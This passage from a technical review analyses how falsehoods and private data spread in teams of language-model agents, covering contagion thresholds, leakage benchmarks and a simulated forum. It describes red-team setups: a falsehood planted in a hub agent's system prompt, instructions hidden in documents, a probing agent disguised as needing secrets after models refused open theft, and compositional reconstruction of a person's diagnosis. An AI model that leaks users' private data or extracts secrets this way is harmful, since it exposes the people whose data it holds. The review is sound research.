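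For small networks, ρ is easy to find by hand. If ten agents all read one another and each holds the falsehood with the same small probability s, the probabilities for the nine agents that each one reads add up to 9s, so ρ is 9. In a star, nine agents exchange messages only with a hub. If the hub holds the falsehood with probability 3s and the others with probability s, the probabilities for the nine agents the hub reads add up to 9s, three times its own. The other nine read only the hub, whose probability is three times theirs, so ρ is 3.

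The per-link transmission rate above which a falsehood grows is therefore three times as high in the star as in the complete network. With δ = 0.18, this threshold for β is 0.06 in the star and 0.02 in the complete network. At β = 0.04, adoption would at first grow by 18 percent a round in the complete network and shrink by 6 percent a round in the star.

The star's advantage comes from having 9 links rather than 45. Its hub lowers the β it can tolerate. A ring of ten agents has one more link than the star, but its largest eigenvalue is only 2, so it tolerates β up to 0.09.

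This calculation assumes that β is the same on every link and in both directions, β and δ never change, attempts are independent, and an agent holding the falsehood exposes all its readers to it every round. It also assumes that adding a reader uses none of the sender's resources. If each sender has a fixed budget, the star loses its advantage. Niu and colleagues prove that the threshold is then the same for every network in which agents are equally susceptible and each has at least one reader.

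The eigenvalue is also misleading for one-way chains, in which each agent reads only the one before it. Nothing an agent writes comes back to it, so ρ is 0 and βρ cannot exceed δ. Yet if β is close to 1, the falsehood will usually reach the end of the chain.

### How well the curves fit

Xie and colleagues first tested the equations on networks of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each network. The agents passed on a random, meaningless codeword, and an agent counted as affected if its output contained the exact string. The researchers chose this to get a clean signal, but as a result the closest fits are for copying rather than belief. Because an agent has no reason to doubt a codeword, it is more like a leaked access key than a rumor.

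They then fitted the same equations to logs in which one message introduced a false claim to a team of four agents. The teams used six popular agent frameworks (software for organizing several agents) and worked on data analysis, contest mathematics and science questions that required looking up a fact. The table gives the fitted values and the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error), which is in percentage points of agents affected.

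| What spread, and where | β | δ | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword, star | 0.67 | 0 | 3 |
| Codeword, one-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 3 |
| Codeword, chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 7 |
| Codeword, complete network | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 |
| False claim, LangChain (chain) | 0.985 | 0.002 | 1 |
| False claim, MetaGPT (chain) | 0.593 | 0 | 22 |
| False claim, CrewAI (star) | 0.22 | 0.02 | 22 |
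| False claim, LangGraph (star) | 0.47 | 0 | 18 |
| False claim, AutoGen (complete) | 0.363 | 0.002 | 17 |
| False claim, CAMEL (complete) | 0.27 | 0.01 | 15 |

The codeword fits are less impressive than they look, because the first of the five rounds supplies the starting value, leaving four points per curve to fit with two adjustable parameters. The fitting procedure also starts every agent at the group's average instead of placing the codeword where the researchers put it.

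With false claims, the errors are large in every framework except LangChain. The fitted β also differs by a factor of about two between the two star frameworks, even though their networks have the same shape. It depends on how each framework words and routes messages, and presumably on the model as well, so these values can't be assumed to hold for another system.

Xie and colleagues prefer their product formula to a common alternative, f = 1 − e^(−β(s₁ + s₂ + …)), partly because the alternative fits the codeword chain much worse, with an error of 13 points. But that poor fit may come from their limiting β to at most 1, rather than from the formula itself. With that limit, the alternative allows a single link at most a 63 percent chance of transmission per round, and fitting the chain requires about 92 percent.

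The threshold has not been properly tested. In the complete and star networks, βρ is far above δ, so the falsehood should spread, and it does. The one-way codeword chain contradicts the criterion, because ρ is 0 but 92 percent of the agents ended up with the codeword. When a filter on messages (one of the defenses covered later) held final adoption to 4 percent in the LangGraph team, the fitted βρ still exceeded δ by 0.07. Slow growth over a few rounds can look like containment. The researchers describe their risk indicator as a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor.

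A separate experiment casts doubt on using a single β for all links. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's system prompt. When that agent was the hub of a star network, the notice reached every agent in both CrewAI and LangGraph. When it was an ordinary worker, the infection rate was only 15.9 percent in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph. Under the equations, a worker with β near 0.5 and δ near 0 would soon convince the hub, which would then convince everyone else. In practice, supervisors seem to persuade workers far more easily than the reverse.

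### Links that improve answers and links that carry errors

Removing links between agents slows the spread of falsehoods, but it also deprives agents of second opinions. Niu and colleagues ask when a network can have enough links to be accurate but few enough to be safe.

In the accuracy model, each agent takes a majority vote among its own answer and its neighbors' answers. All answers are independent and have the same chance of being right. If that chance is 65 percent and the target accuracy is 90 percent, an agent needs 17 votes, its own and those of 16 neighbors.

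For safety, R must stay below 1. Let τ be the average number of times an agent repeats an error to each neighbor before it is corrected, and q the chance that one exposure leads the neighbor to adopt and repeat it. Then R = qτρ, where ρ is again the largest eigenvalue. In an undirected network, ρ is at least the average number of links per agent, so if every agent needs at least k links for accuracy, R is at least qτk for any arrangement of the links. When qτk is 1 or more, no network meets both requirements. When it is below 1, the safest accurate network gives every agent exactly k links, if such a network exists.

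In their example there are 32 agents and τ is 0.12:

- If q is 1/6, every network keeps R below 1, so designers can add as many links as they like.
- If q is 1/3, networks in which every agent has the same number of links work with 16 to 24 links each.
- If q is 2/3, even 16 links give an R of 1.28, and no network works.

The proof is sound, but the voting assumption is optimistic because agents that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case where all 17 voters err together, the vote is right 65 percent of the time, no better than one agent. Correlated errors raise the number of links needed to reach the target accuracy and can make that target unreachable, so the safe range in the example is probably too wide.

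Niu and colleagues also ran 21,000 simulations of an error spreading among 32 artificial agents that acted at random according to the model's rules. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents repeated the error. With q at 1/3, the outbreak rate rose from 4.6 percent at R = 0.64 to 19.6 percent at R = 1.2. So in a group this small, whether R is above or below 1 does not determine whether an outbreak occurs. With a fixed total budget per sender and R held at 1.2, the outbreak rate still ranged from 16 to 28 percent depending on the number of links. The simulations used no language models, so they test the mathematics rather than the behavior of agents.

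The same researchers ran one experiment with a real model, in which six copies of grok-4.3 answered 36 invented questions with two possible answers each. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74 and 90 percent. False reports from neighbors came with a stated reliability of 80 percent. An average of 0.67 immediate neighbors accepted the first agent's false report when each agent had two links, compared with 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five.

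These averages follow almost entirely from the design. Two of the six private sources had a stated reliability below 80 percent, and in all 420 decisions the model followed the more reliable source or, in a tie, answered that it was unsure. So a third of exposed neighbors accepted the report, and the averages are exactly a third of two, four and five links. Niu and colleagues say that this checks the mechanism and does not estimate how susceptible agents are in ordinary use. In the 12 questions they followed to the end, the false report reached 20 percent of the other agents with two links and 33 percent with four or five. It stopped there because the remaining agents had better sources, even though the first agent convinced more than one neighbor on average.

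### Other reproduction numbers

Published values of R0 for agents mostly fall between about 0.8 and 2, but they don't measure the same thing. For teams under attack, Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gives 0.86 for a ring, 1.13 for a complete network and 1.21 for a "scale-free" one. The teams had six agents, built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, and answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Six agents are too few for a network to be meaningfully scale-free. More seriously, Jamshidi computes R0 from an assumed formula for the probability of adoption, without counting who adopted a claim from whom. One table gives an R0 of 0.34 for a single agent working alone, although it has no other agents to pass a claim to. For teams that were not attacked, R0 is 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another.

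In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) measures influence between pairs of agents. Three agents judged one another's work, and Liu recorded how far each one's preferred way of reasoning shifted after another agent had judged it. The resulting matrix has a largest eigenvalue of about 1.3, which Liu treats as above the threshold for a cascade. But Liu sets each agent's influence on itself to 1, so the eigenvalue cannot fall below 1, as the paper acknowledges. In a more informative control experiment, all three agents had the same neutral instructions, and the eigenvalue rose to about 1.5. Liu concludes that the shared model matters more than the instructions. Shared-cause confounding would produce the same pattern, since copies of one model may drift toward the same habits without influencing one another.

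The choice of spreading model can also change the estimated R0. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) simulated 24 agents evacuating a building, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite choosing their emotions. The share of alarmed agents rose from 5 to 47 percent within 20 seconds, then settled near 22 percent. An SIS model, in which agents can become alarmed again, fitted this curve with a typical error of 7.6 points, and separate fits to the 20 runs gave a median R0 of 1.4. An SIR model, in which they cannot, had an error of 12.8 points and gave an R0 of 5.0, which Durupinar calls uninterpretable.

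Neither model captured both the rise and the fall in alarm. Alarm fell as the agents reached safety, so part of the recovery in the equations reflected the agents' changed situation. In a shorter version of the evacuation, neighbors' alarm no longer predicted an agent's next change of mood once the analysis controlled for differences between runs and a general trend over time. Some of the apparent contagion may therefore have been many agents reacting to the same emergency.

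*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied instructions that copy themselves between assistants. Using three large runs per model, it estimated that each assistant affected early on passed the instructions to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. However, 53 percent of affected assistants passed them to nobody, and the most prolific 20 percent caused 69 percent of transmissions.

### A first attempt on Moltbook

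All these experiments took place in closed settings. The closest thing to a fit on a large open platform is in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026), which covers 90,704 agents in Moltbook's first three weeks. They looked for phrases of two to five words that at least two agents had posted, treated the earliest post as the source, and modeled how an agent's chance of using a phrase depended on how often the agent had been exposed to it.

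They report that adoption rises with exposure but with diminishing returns. If exposure is a simple count, the coefficients of their main model imply that an agent has about a 1 percent chance of adopting a phrase after one exposure and a 9 percent chance after ten. Over that range, each extra exposure raises the chance by more than the last, and the leveling off comes later. In their second model, which predicts how soon an agent adopts a phrase, each additional exposure is instead associated with a 47 percent lower rate of adoption. One possible reason is that agents inclined to use a phrase do so early, so those who reach many exposures without adopting it are mostly uninterested.

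Neither model gives a reproduction number or a threshold. Shared two-word phrases, the unit of spread, are also very weak evidence of transmission, because two agents writing about the same topic will have many of them in common even if neither has read the other.

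## Experiments on confidential information in teams of agents

Experimenters give a team of agents a job and some invented private facts. Whether sharing a fact counts as a leak depends on who receives it, so the experimenters write down who may know each fact, then search the team's messages and files for facts that reached anyone else.

### Adding agents adds wrong recipients

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, tested whether the way a team is organized can by itself send a secret to the wrong agent. They used 485 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and in each one they tracked a single private fact. They ran every scenario in six topologies (a topology is the pattern of who can send information to whom), which fall into three types:

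- Coordinator–worker: one agent hands out work to either one or six others.
- Peer-to-peer: four, seven or ten agents can all write to one another.
- Hierarchical: a lead agent directs two sub-coordinators, which direct four workers.

In its original version, each scenario has a team of one coordinator and one worker. The larger teams add agents that have roles in the task but no permission to see the private fact. The researchers searched seven channels: the final output, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs, and files the agents produced.

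Surface leakage is the share of scenarios with at least one unauthorized disclosure in any channel. It stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 percent in every topology. New-agent disclosure, the share of scenarios in which the fact reached one of the extra agents, varied far more:

| Topology | New-agent disclosure |
|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 0% |
| Coordinator and six workers | 34.4–38.6% |
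| Peer-to-peer, four to ten agents | 43.1–47.8% |
| Hierarchy of seven agents | 49.9–52.2% |

The ranges cover three conditions: no adversary, an outsider who targets the final output, and an insider who targets the internal channels. Adversaries made little difference. In the hierarchy, the rate was 49.9 percent without an adversary and 52.2 percent with an insider.

Surface leakage counts a scenario once, however many agents learn the fact, so it can stay flat while new-agent disclosure rises. Suppose a coordinator sends a worker a patient's diagnosis when the worker needs only the appointment time. That scenario counts as one leak. If the coordinator sends the same message to six workers, the scenario still counts as one leak, but five more agents know the diagnosis. A larger team can therefore spread a secret to more agents even if a first disclosure is no more likely.

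The rise from 0 percent is partly due to the definition, because a team without extra agents cannot leak to one. The figure of about 50 percent also depends on the rule that no extra agent may see the fact. A company that added a sub-coordinator might well authorize it to see the fact, and the same message would then not be a leak.

By a third measure, the fact reached some unauthorized recipient, new or original, in 84 to 86 percent of scenarios. Every such flow should also count as surface leakage, so surface leakage should be at least 84 percent. It is lower, and Ogundoyin and Ikram don't explain why.

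They also studied what prompts a disclosure by scripting each turn in longer runs to serve a purpose, such as handing over a case or closing it. Agents revealed the private fact in 26 percent of turns where one agent asked another to confirm a specific value, and in less than 3 percent of turns of any other kind. So even runs without an adversary included some direct questions about the secret.

### The software and the model matter too

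Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same scenarios in eight software frameworks, keeping the model, prompts and tools the same. Leakage ranged from 43.4 percent in AutoGen to 0.3 percent in Google ADK, a roughly 150-fold difference. It was above 20 percent in AutoGen, LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI, and below 1 percent in the other four.

These percentages are shares of channel events, such as single messages or memory writes, not of scenarios. A framework that records many routine events would score lower for the same number of leaks, so the 150-fold figure doesn't measure the relative risk to users. Agents in some frameworks also garbled the private values. Where the researchers could check, AutoGen agents reproduced values correctly 87 percent of the time and LlamaIndex agents only 36 percent. The gap between the two groups of frameworks remained when the researchers counted only values reproduced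 exactly.

The framework also affects how far a secret travels within a given topology. In the seven-agent hierarchy, new-agent disclosure was 49.9 percent in LangGraph and 24.7 percent in AutoGen. In runs where every extra agent was at least two steps away from the first agent to hold the secret, it was 60.3 percent in LangGraph and 2.8 percent in AutoGen.

The likely reason is that AutoGen agents pass information along by writing new messages, so a secret spreads only if each agent along the way repeats it. This resembles the cascade models, in which every step can fail. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read, so a designer can't tell from the organization chart which agents will read what.

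Changing the model had a similarly large effect. In the larger LangGraph teams, new-agent disclosure was 57 to 66 percent with GPT-5-mini and 9 to 12 percent with Gemini-3.7-Flash. In the hierarchy, Gemini agents passed on identifiers such as phone and account numbers less than 4 percent of the time, but criminal histories 64 percent of the time.

### Leaks that an output audit misses

Companies often check only what an AI system finally tells the user. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how much such a check would miss. They ran 1,000 scenarios on five models, all released in 2024, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. A typical scenario has 29 private fields, of which the task needs three. A run leaks on a channel if at least one of the other fields appears there. The researchers obtained 4,979 usable pairs of runs:

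| Where the leak appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, two agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Any of these channels, two agents | 68.9% |

Splitting the job between two agents reduced leaks of confidential information in the final output but increased them across the whole system. The reduction may have little to do with teamwork, because the coordinator also received a more structured version of the task, as El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge.

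In 68.9 percent of all runs, information leaked somewhere, and in 41.7 percent it leaked through an internal channel while the final output was clean. An audit of outputs alone would therefore miss about 60 percent of the leaking runs, and 57 percent of the runs that passed it would still contain a leak. The paper's abstract understates the problem by giving 41.7 percent as the share of violations that an output audit misses, when that figure is a share of all runs.

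A low leak rate in final outputs can be especially misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in only 3.3 percent of final outputs, the lowest rate of the five models, but an audit of those outputs would miss 88 percent of its leaking runs. Mistral Large leaked in 47.5 percent of final outputs, and the same audit would catch about half of its leaking runs.

Internal messages probably leak so much because agents tend to delegate a task by forwarding everything they know about it. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) proposes another reason, that models disclose more personal data to agents than to humans.

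It is debatable whether all of this counts as leaking, because the two agents work on the same task for the same organization and an outsider may never see their messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues apply data minimization, the legal principle that each part of a system should get only the data it needs, and say that oversharing between agents is not the same as a breach. But it makes a breach easier, since the second agent can save the data or send it elsewhere. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, agents put unneeded private data into the inputs of external tools in 62 to 86 percent of scenarios.

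Half of the main scenarios included an attack, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a document. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that these attacks raised leakage in internal messages from about 30 percent to 68.8 percent. Their own breakdown contradicts this, since leakage was 69.3 percent in scenarios without an attack and 66.3 percent under the strongest attacks. The 30 percent figure comes from a separate test of four frameworks, so differences in the scenarios or software seem to explain the gap better.

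### Distance from a probing agent

In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent in the team the job of getting the secret. In their MAMA experiment, another agent received a synthetic document containing private details, such as an adoption certificate. The whole team then discussed a general question that could be answered without those details, such as why adoption certificates have identification numbers.

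The probing agent was told to seek information as though the task required it. The researchers had first told it openly to steal data, but the models often refused. The other two to four agents simply cooperated. After at most ten rounds, the researchers counted how many of 104 private items appeared in the probing agent's last message or could be inferred from it.

The experiments compared six topologies: a chain, a circle, a tree, a star, a star whose outer agents also form a ring, and a complete network. Denser networks generally leaked more. With six agents running Llama 3.1 70B, the probing agent recovered 25.3 percent of the items in the complete network and 13.0 percent in the chain. With GPT-4o, the figures were 4.5 and 2.2 percent, a difference of only about two items.

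Distance seems to explain most of the effect of density. With Llama, leakage fell steadily as the probing agent moved along the six-agent chain, away from a target at one end:

| Steps between target and probing agent | Items recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

Leakage roughly halves with each step along the chain, as it would if each agent passed on about half of what it received. When the two agents were neighbors in the chain, leakage averaged 25.0 percent across all positions, almost exactly the same as in the complete network, where all agents are neighbors. The many extra routes in the complete network therefore added almost nothing, and its density mattered because it put every agent next to the target.

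Hubs also shorten the distance between agents. In the six-agent star, the probing agent recovered 26 to 31 percent of items when it or the target was the hub, but 12.8 percent when both were outer agents. Linking neighboring outer agents raised recovery between outer agents to 25.3 percent.

Placing an agent with secrets several steps from any agent it can't trust would help only if information has to travel by message, since Ogundoyin and Ikram found that leakage didn't fall with distance in LangGraph's shared state.

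Leakage also depended on the type of information. In the Llama runs, times and places leaked most often, names rarely leaked, and regulated identifiers such as Social Security numbers almost never did. This fits the Gemini results, where agents protected account numbers but passed on narrative details. Models seem better at recognizing secrets that are obviously sensitive. MAMA's rates come from runs in which one agent was trying to extract the data, so they do not estimate how often cooperative teams leak by accident.

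### When the secret is useful for the task

The agents in MAMA could keep quiet without harming their work. Often an agent has to use a private fact without revealing it. AgentSocialBench, the set of scenarios by Wang and Jiang described earlier, tests this in more than 300 scenarios with eight models. Without any privacy guidance, agents leaked the following shares of private information:

| Situation | Range across eight models |
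|---|---|
| One user's agents coordinate across domains | 0.40–0.67 |
| An agent talks to another person for its user | 0.21–0.30 |
| Agents of different users coordinate | 0.14–0.29 |
| Group chat | 0.16–0.30 |

Wang and Jiang attribute the high rates in the first row to the weaker boundaries within one user's team. In one of their scenarios, Sarah is having chemotherapy, and her friends want to plan a hike. Her health agent can ask her social agent for a short, shaded trail without giving the reason. If it also mentions the chemotherapy, the social agent has that information in its context when it writes to her friends, so a leak inside the team can lead to a leak outside it.

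The ratio between the rows is only approximate because the researchers compute the cross-domain score per private item and the between-user score per user. Still, the cross-domain rate was the highest for every model.

Models that leaked more did not reliably complete more tasks. Kimi K2.5 had the highest cross-domain leakage and completed 93 percent of its tasks across all situations, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 94 percent with a cross-domain leakage rate of 0.50. But GPT-5 Mini, which leaked least across domains, also completed the fewest tasks, at 68 percent.

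Staying silent hurts an agent even more in a negotiation. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 negotiation scenarios among three to seven agents, each with private facts that affect which deals it can accept. In one, the agents discuss a renewable energy project, and a public official's agent knows that a secret data center will soon raise demand. That agent urges another to move quickly because a large new project is coming, which reveals much of the secret without naming the data center.

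In one condition, the researchers told each agent which facts it must not disclose and described the penalty for doing so. In the other, the agents had to work out for themselves what was private. The table shows the share of private facts that agents revealed or hinted at:

| Model | Told not to disclose | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.5% | 39.5% |
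| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4 | 56.0% | 61.4% |

(The abstract gives 35.1 percent as GPT-5's rate under explicit instructions, but that is the rate without them.)

Most of these leaks were hints, and agents under instructions fully disclosed only 5 to 10.5 percent of private facts. Some hinting is hard to avoid, since an agent that rejects every slow schedule reveals that it is in a hurry. Human negotiators also drop hints, so the rates would be easier to interpret alongside a figure for people doing the same task. Leaking did not produce many agreements. Even without the instruction, all agents accepted the same proposal in at most 13.5 percent of negotiations.

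### Secrets that no single message contains

A secret can also leak without appearing in any message. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies compositional leakage, in which someone combines harmless answers from several agents to work out a fact that none of them stated. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, distinguishes this from ordinary inference, in which one response is enough to deduce the fact.

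Suppose Ana works at a company with 600 employees. A colleague has heard that someone there asked for a change in duties because of epilepsy, and wants to know who. Three of the company's agents hold parts of the request. Each refuses to give a name but answers one question about the person who made it:

| Answer | Employees who fit this answer | Employees who fit all answers so far |
|---|---|---|
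| The person works in the Denver office | 50 | 50 |
| The person works the early shift | 120 | 10 |
| The person joined this year | 60 | 1 |

The staff directory lists everyone's office, shift and starting date, so the colleague can use it to identify Ana as the only match. A filter that checked each answer separately would find neither a name nor a diagnosis. Models also seem least inclined to protect ordinary details like these.

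Patil and colleagues showed that this kind of reconstruction can work against teams of language models. Asking the agents to reason step by step before answering blocked only 31 to 39 percent of attempts, according to Ogundoyin and Ikram's summary of the paper.

In their own experiments, however, Ogundoyin and Ikram found no compositional leakage. They took 172,949 pairs of agents in which neither agent had the private fact, pooled what each pair had seen, and asked a model judge whether the pair could work out the fact. The judge flagged 503 pairs, but manual checks rejected all of them.

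The scenarios may explain the difference, because nobody designed them to contain clues that fit together, and some of the private facts, such as account numbers, were nearly impossible to deduce. Testing only pairs is another limitation. In the example, any two of the three answers still leave between 5 and 12 employees if the traits are unrelated, so a test of pairs would have missed Ana. Compositional leakage is possible when someone knows which questions to ask, but how often it happens in ordinary teamwork is unknown.

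### Rates that cannot be set side by side

All five experiments report leakage as a rate, but they count different things:

| Experiment | Pressure to disclose | What the rate counts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogundoyin and Ikram, topologies | Teamwork, with or without an adversary | Scenarios in which one tracked fact reached an extra agent | 0–52% |
| Ogundoyin and Ikram, frameworks | Teamwork | Channel events that contain the tracked fact | 0.3–43% |
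| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Teamwork, with attacks in half the scenarios | Runs in which any forbidden field appeared on a channel | 27% (output), 69% (messages) |
| Liu and colleagues | One agent probes for the secret | Private items that the probing agent recovered | 1–30% |
| Wang and Jiang | Teamwork, no privacy guidance | Private information stated or hinted at | 40–67% (across domains), 14–29% (between users) |
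| Juneja and colleagues | Negotiation, told not to disclose | Private facts stated or hinted at | 25–56% |

The most misleading comparison would be between a rate per run and a rate per item. Suppose a scenario has 26 forbidden fields and an agent has an independent 4 percent chance of leaking each one. The share of runs with at least one leak is then 1 − 0.96^26, or 65 percent. So the 69 percent that El Yagoubi and colleagues found in internal messages and the 1 to 5 percent that Liu and colleagues found with GPT-4o could come from agents that are equally likely to leak any given item. These two numbers are therefore not evidence that cooperative agents leak more than agents under attack.

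Ogundoyin and Ikram's experiment and AgentLeak draw on the same collection of scenarios, but their per-scenario leakage rates measure different things. The surface leakage of about 61 percent in Ogundoyin and Ikram's experiment is the share of scenarios in which one chosen fact leaked, whereas the 69 percent in AgentLeak is the share in which at least one of roughly 26 facts leaked. The first result is therefore worse than it looks beside the second.

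AgentSocialBench and MAGPIE have the most similar measures of leakage, since both count hints as well as explicit disclosures. But they use different judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, which may disagree about whether a remark is a hint. In MAGPIE, GPT-5 also judged its own outputs along with those of other models. The difference between the two benchmarks' rates therefore can't show how much negotiation adds to leakage. Comparisons within one experiment, such as between near and distant agents or between messages and final output, are much safer.

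The private facts in all five experiments are invented or come from synthetic documents. The runs are also short, with at most 10 rounds in MAGPIE and MAMA and 20 turns in Ogundoyin and Ikram's longest tests. *Loose Lips* (2026) notes that AgentLeak does not isolate leaks in conversations between agents with persistent memory, which is how Ana's agent leaked her diagnosis.

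## A simulated social network: does one agent's disclosure prompt another's?

Agents in a work team share private facts partly because the task gives them a reason to. A forum usually gives them no such reason, but people on forums often answer one personal story with another, and agents might do the same. Priyanshu and colleagues tested this on their simulated copy of Moltbook. They first let thousands of agents post freely, then sent single agents into frozen copies of the resulting forum.

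### Twenty-five days of unscripted posting

The researchers took 6,105 early posts from Moltbook, kept the 2,533 in which an agent introduced itself, and turned each one into a persona with a name, typical vocabulary and preferred communities. Each agent had an invented user, whose private profile held about 97 facts on topics such as health, money, work and legal trouble. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano each ran about a third of the agents.

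The forum had 124 communities. The program activated about 20 percent of the agents on each of 25 simulated days. Active agents could browse, search, vote and write. In total, the agents wrote 29,945 posts and 81,264 replies.

GPT-5 nano then served as the model judge. It read one post or reply at a time, along with the profile of the author's user, and marked which of ten areas of private information the text revealed. One mark was enough to make the item a leak. On their website, Priyanshu and colleagues add that the text had to state the entire value of a fact, so "Ana has a neurological condition" would not count if the profile lists epilepsy. (It is unclear how this fits with the pattern matching that the paper also describes.)

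The judge never saw the surrounding thread, so other agents' disclosures could not influence it. But contextual integrity requires taking the setting into account, which the judge could not do. Priyanshu and colleagues therefore call their leak counts an upper bound. They report no human check of the judge's labels, which is a concern when leaks are rare. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean replies, false alarms would make up more than half of a measured leak rate of 1.8 percent.

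About 2,500 of the 111,209 items, or 2.2 percent, leaked private information. General identity information, such as names and addresses, appeared in 1,496 of them, employment information in 921, scheduling information in 812 and mental health information in 767. One item could leak more than one type of information.

On their website, Priyanshu and colleagues describe the growth in the total number of leaks as linear, which means a constant rate of about 100 leaks a day. They point to this steady rise as a sign that long participation erodes privacy, but a running total rises even if agents become no more likely to leak. If each disclosure had made later ones more likely and the effect had built up, the total would have risen faster over time.

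### Leaks that follow leaks

The main evidence for contagion comes from consecutive replies in the same thread. Overall, 1.8 percent of replies leaked, but the rate was 12.8 percent after a leaking reply and 1.6 percent after a clean one. The paper's abstract and results report this eightfold increase, but its introduction gives an increase of 5.1 times, which matches no ratio of these three rates.

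Priyanshu and colleagues do not estimate how much of the forum's leakage this effect could explain. The following rough calculation is not in their paper, but it needs only their rates. Treat a thread as a chain of replies in which the chance of a leak depends only on whether the previous reply leaked. If p is the long-run share of replies that leak, then

p = 0.128p + 0.016(1 − p)

so p = 0.016/0.888, or 1.8 percent. This agrees with the overall rate, as it would for any long sequence of replies with these two rates, so the agreement is not evidence of contagion.

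If a leak had no effect on the next reply, the overall leak rate would be 1.6 percent. Carry-over between adjacent replies adds only 0.2 percentage points to that rate and accounts for about 11 percent of all leaks. Its contribution is small, despite the eightfold increase after a leak, because only about one reply in 55 comes right after one.

The same rates give a reproduction number, R, the average number of further leaks that one leak directly causes. A leak raises the chance that the next reply leaks from 0.016 to 0.128, so it causes about 0.11 further leaks per direct successor. If each leak has one successor, R is 0.11, and a chain that starts with one leak averages 1.13 leaks in total. R would reach 1 only if each leak had about nine direct successors, all affected this strongly, but the average post on the forum drew 2.7 replies.

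This calculation leaves out several ways in which a disclosure could have a wider effect:

- Memory. An agent could read a disclosure, save a note about it, and disclose something itself days later in another thread. The calculation would treat that leak as spontaneous.
- Top-level posts. If the 1.8 percent rate covers replies only, the totals imply that top-level posts leaked roughly 3.5 percent of the time. The chain ignores their influence on replies and on other posts.
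- Ranking. Agents could sort a community's posts by popularity, so one disclosure near the top might reach hundreds of them.

Ranking could matter a great deal on a real platform. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) measured inequality during Moltbook's first 12 days using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one account has nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.60 for posts written and 0.99 for upvotes received. A disclosure in one of the few popular posts could easily have more than nine readers who then write something.

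### The same numbers without contagion

The figure of 0.11 could also be far too high because a shared cause may prompt both agents' disclosures. In a thread that opens with "Introduce yourself and your human," Ben's agent might mention his employer whether or not Ana's agent has just mentioned her epilepsy.

There is good reason to suspect that differences between communities also make leaks follow leaks. Leakage was below 2 percent in communities about memory and agent tools, and above 16 percent in the one for introductions. Priyanshu and colleagues argue that an agent's community matters about as much as its model.

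An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the forum has only two kinds of thread, and every agent ignores what the others disclose:

| Kind of thread | Share of all replies | Chance that a reply leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 9% | 16% |
| Other topics | 91% | 0.4% |

The overall leak rate is 1.8 percent, and about 80 percent of leaks occur in personal threads. A leak is therefore strong evidence that the next reply is also in a personal thread. Without any contagion, the next reply would leak 12.9 percent of the time after a leak and 1.6 percent of the time after a clean reply, almost exactly the published rates.

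The shares in the table are made up, and the introductions community may well have held less than 9 percent of replies. But threads within a community also differ in topic, so shared topics could plausibly account for much, perhaps all, of the eightfold increase.

The statisticians Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the general problem with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might say yes because Joey's example would inspire him, because the two became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because both were on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapsed in November 1940, when jumping was safer than staying.

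Shalizi and Thomas prove that when a hidden trait affects both who is connected and how they behave, it can be impossible to identify influence from observation alone without strong assumptions. For example, Joey's past jumps suggest that he loves thrills. Because Ian is his friend, Ian is more likely to love thrills too, and so more likely to jump. Joey's behavior therefore predicts Ian's even if Ian never notices what Joey does.

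Agents on the simulated forum chose which threads to join, so chatty agents may have gathered in the same ones. This would be homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to form ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes it from environmental confounding, in which connected individuals share surroundings that affect them. The introductions thread is an example of environmental confounding, because its opening post invites every agent to disclose.

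Two further causes could produce the same pattern. An agent that has disclosed something once may well do so again, and Priyanshu and colleagues don't mention excluding pairs of replies by the same agent. The judge's mistakes could also cluster within a thread. In a thread about night shifts, for instance, the judge might mistake several general remarks for facts about the users' schedules.

None of this rules out contagion. Priyanshu and colleagues describe one thread that opened with a neutral post. Agents that replied early volunteered names, ages, employers and health details, and later agents added family history that nobody had asked for. This looks a lot like one disclosure prompting another, but it is a single example the researchers selected. Comparing consecutive replies within the same community would be an easy improvement because it would remove differences between communities,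 though not between threads.

### One agent in a frozen forum

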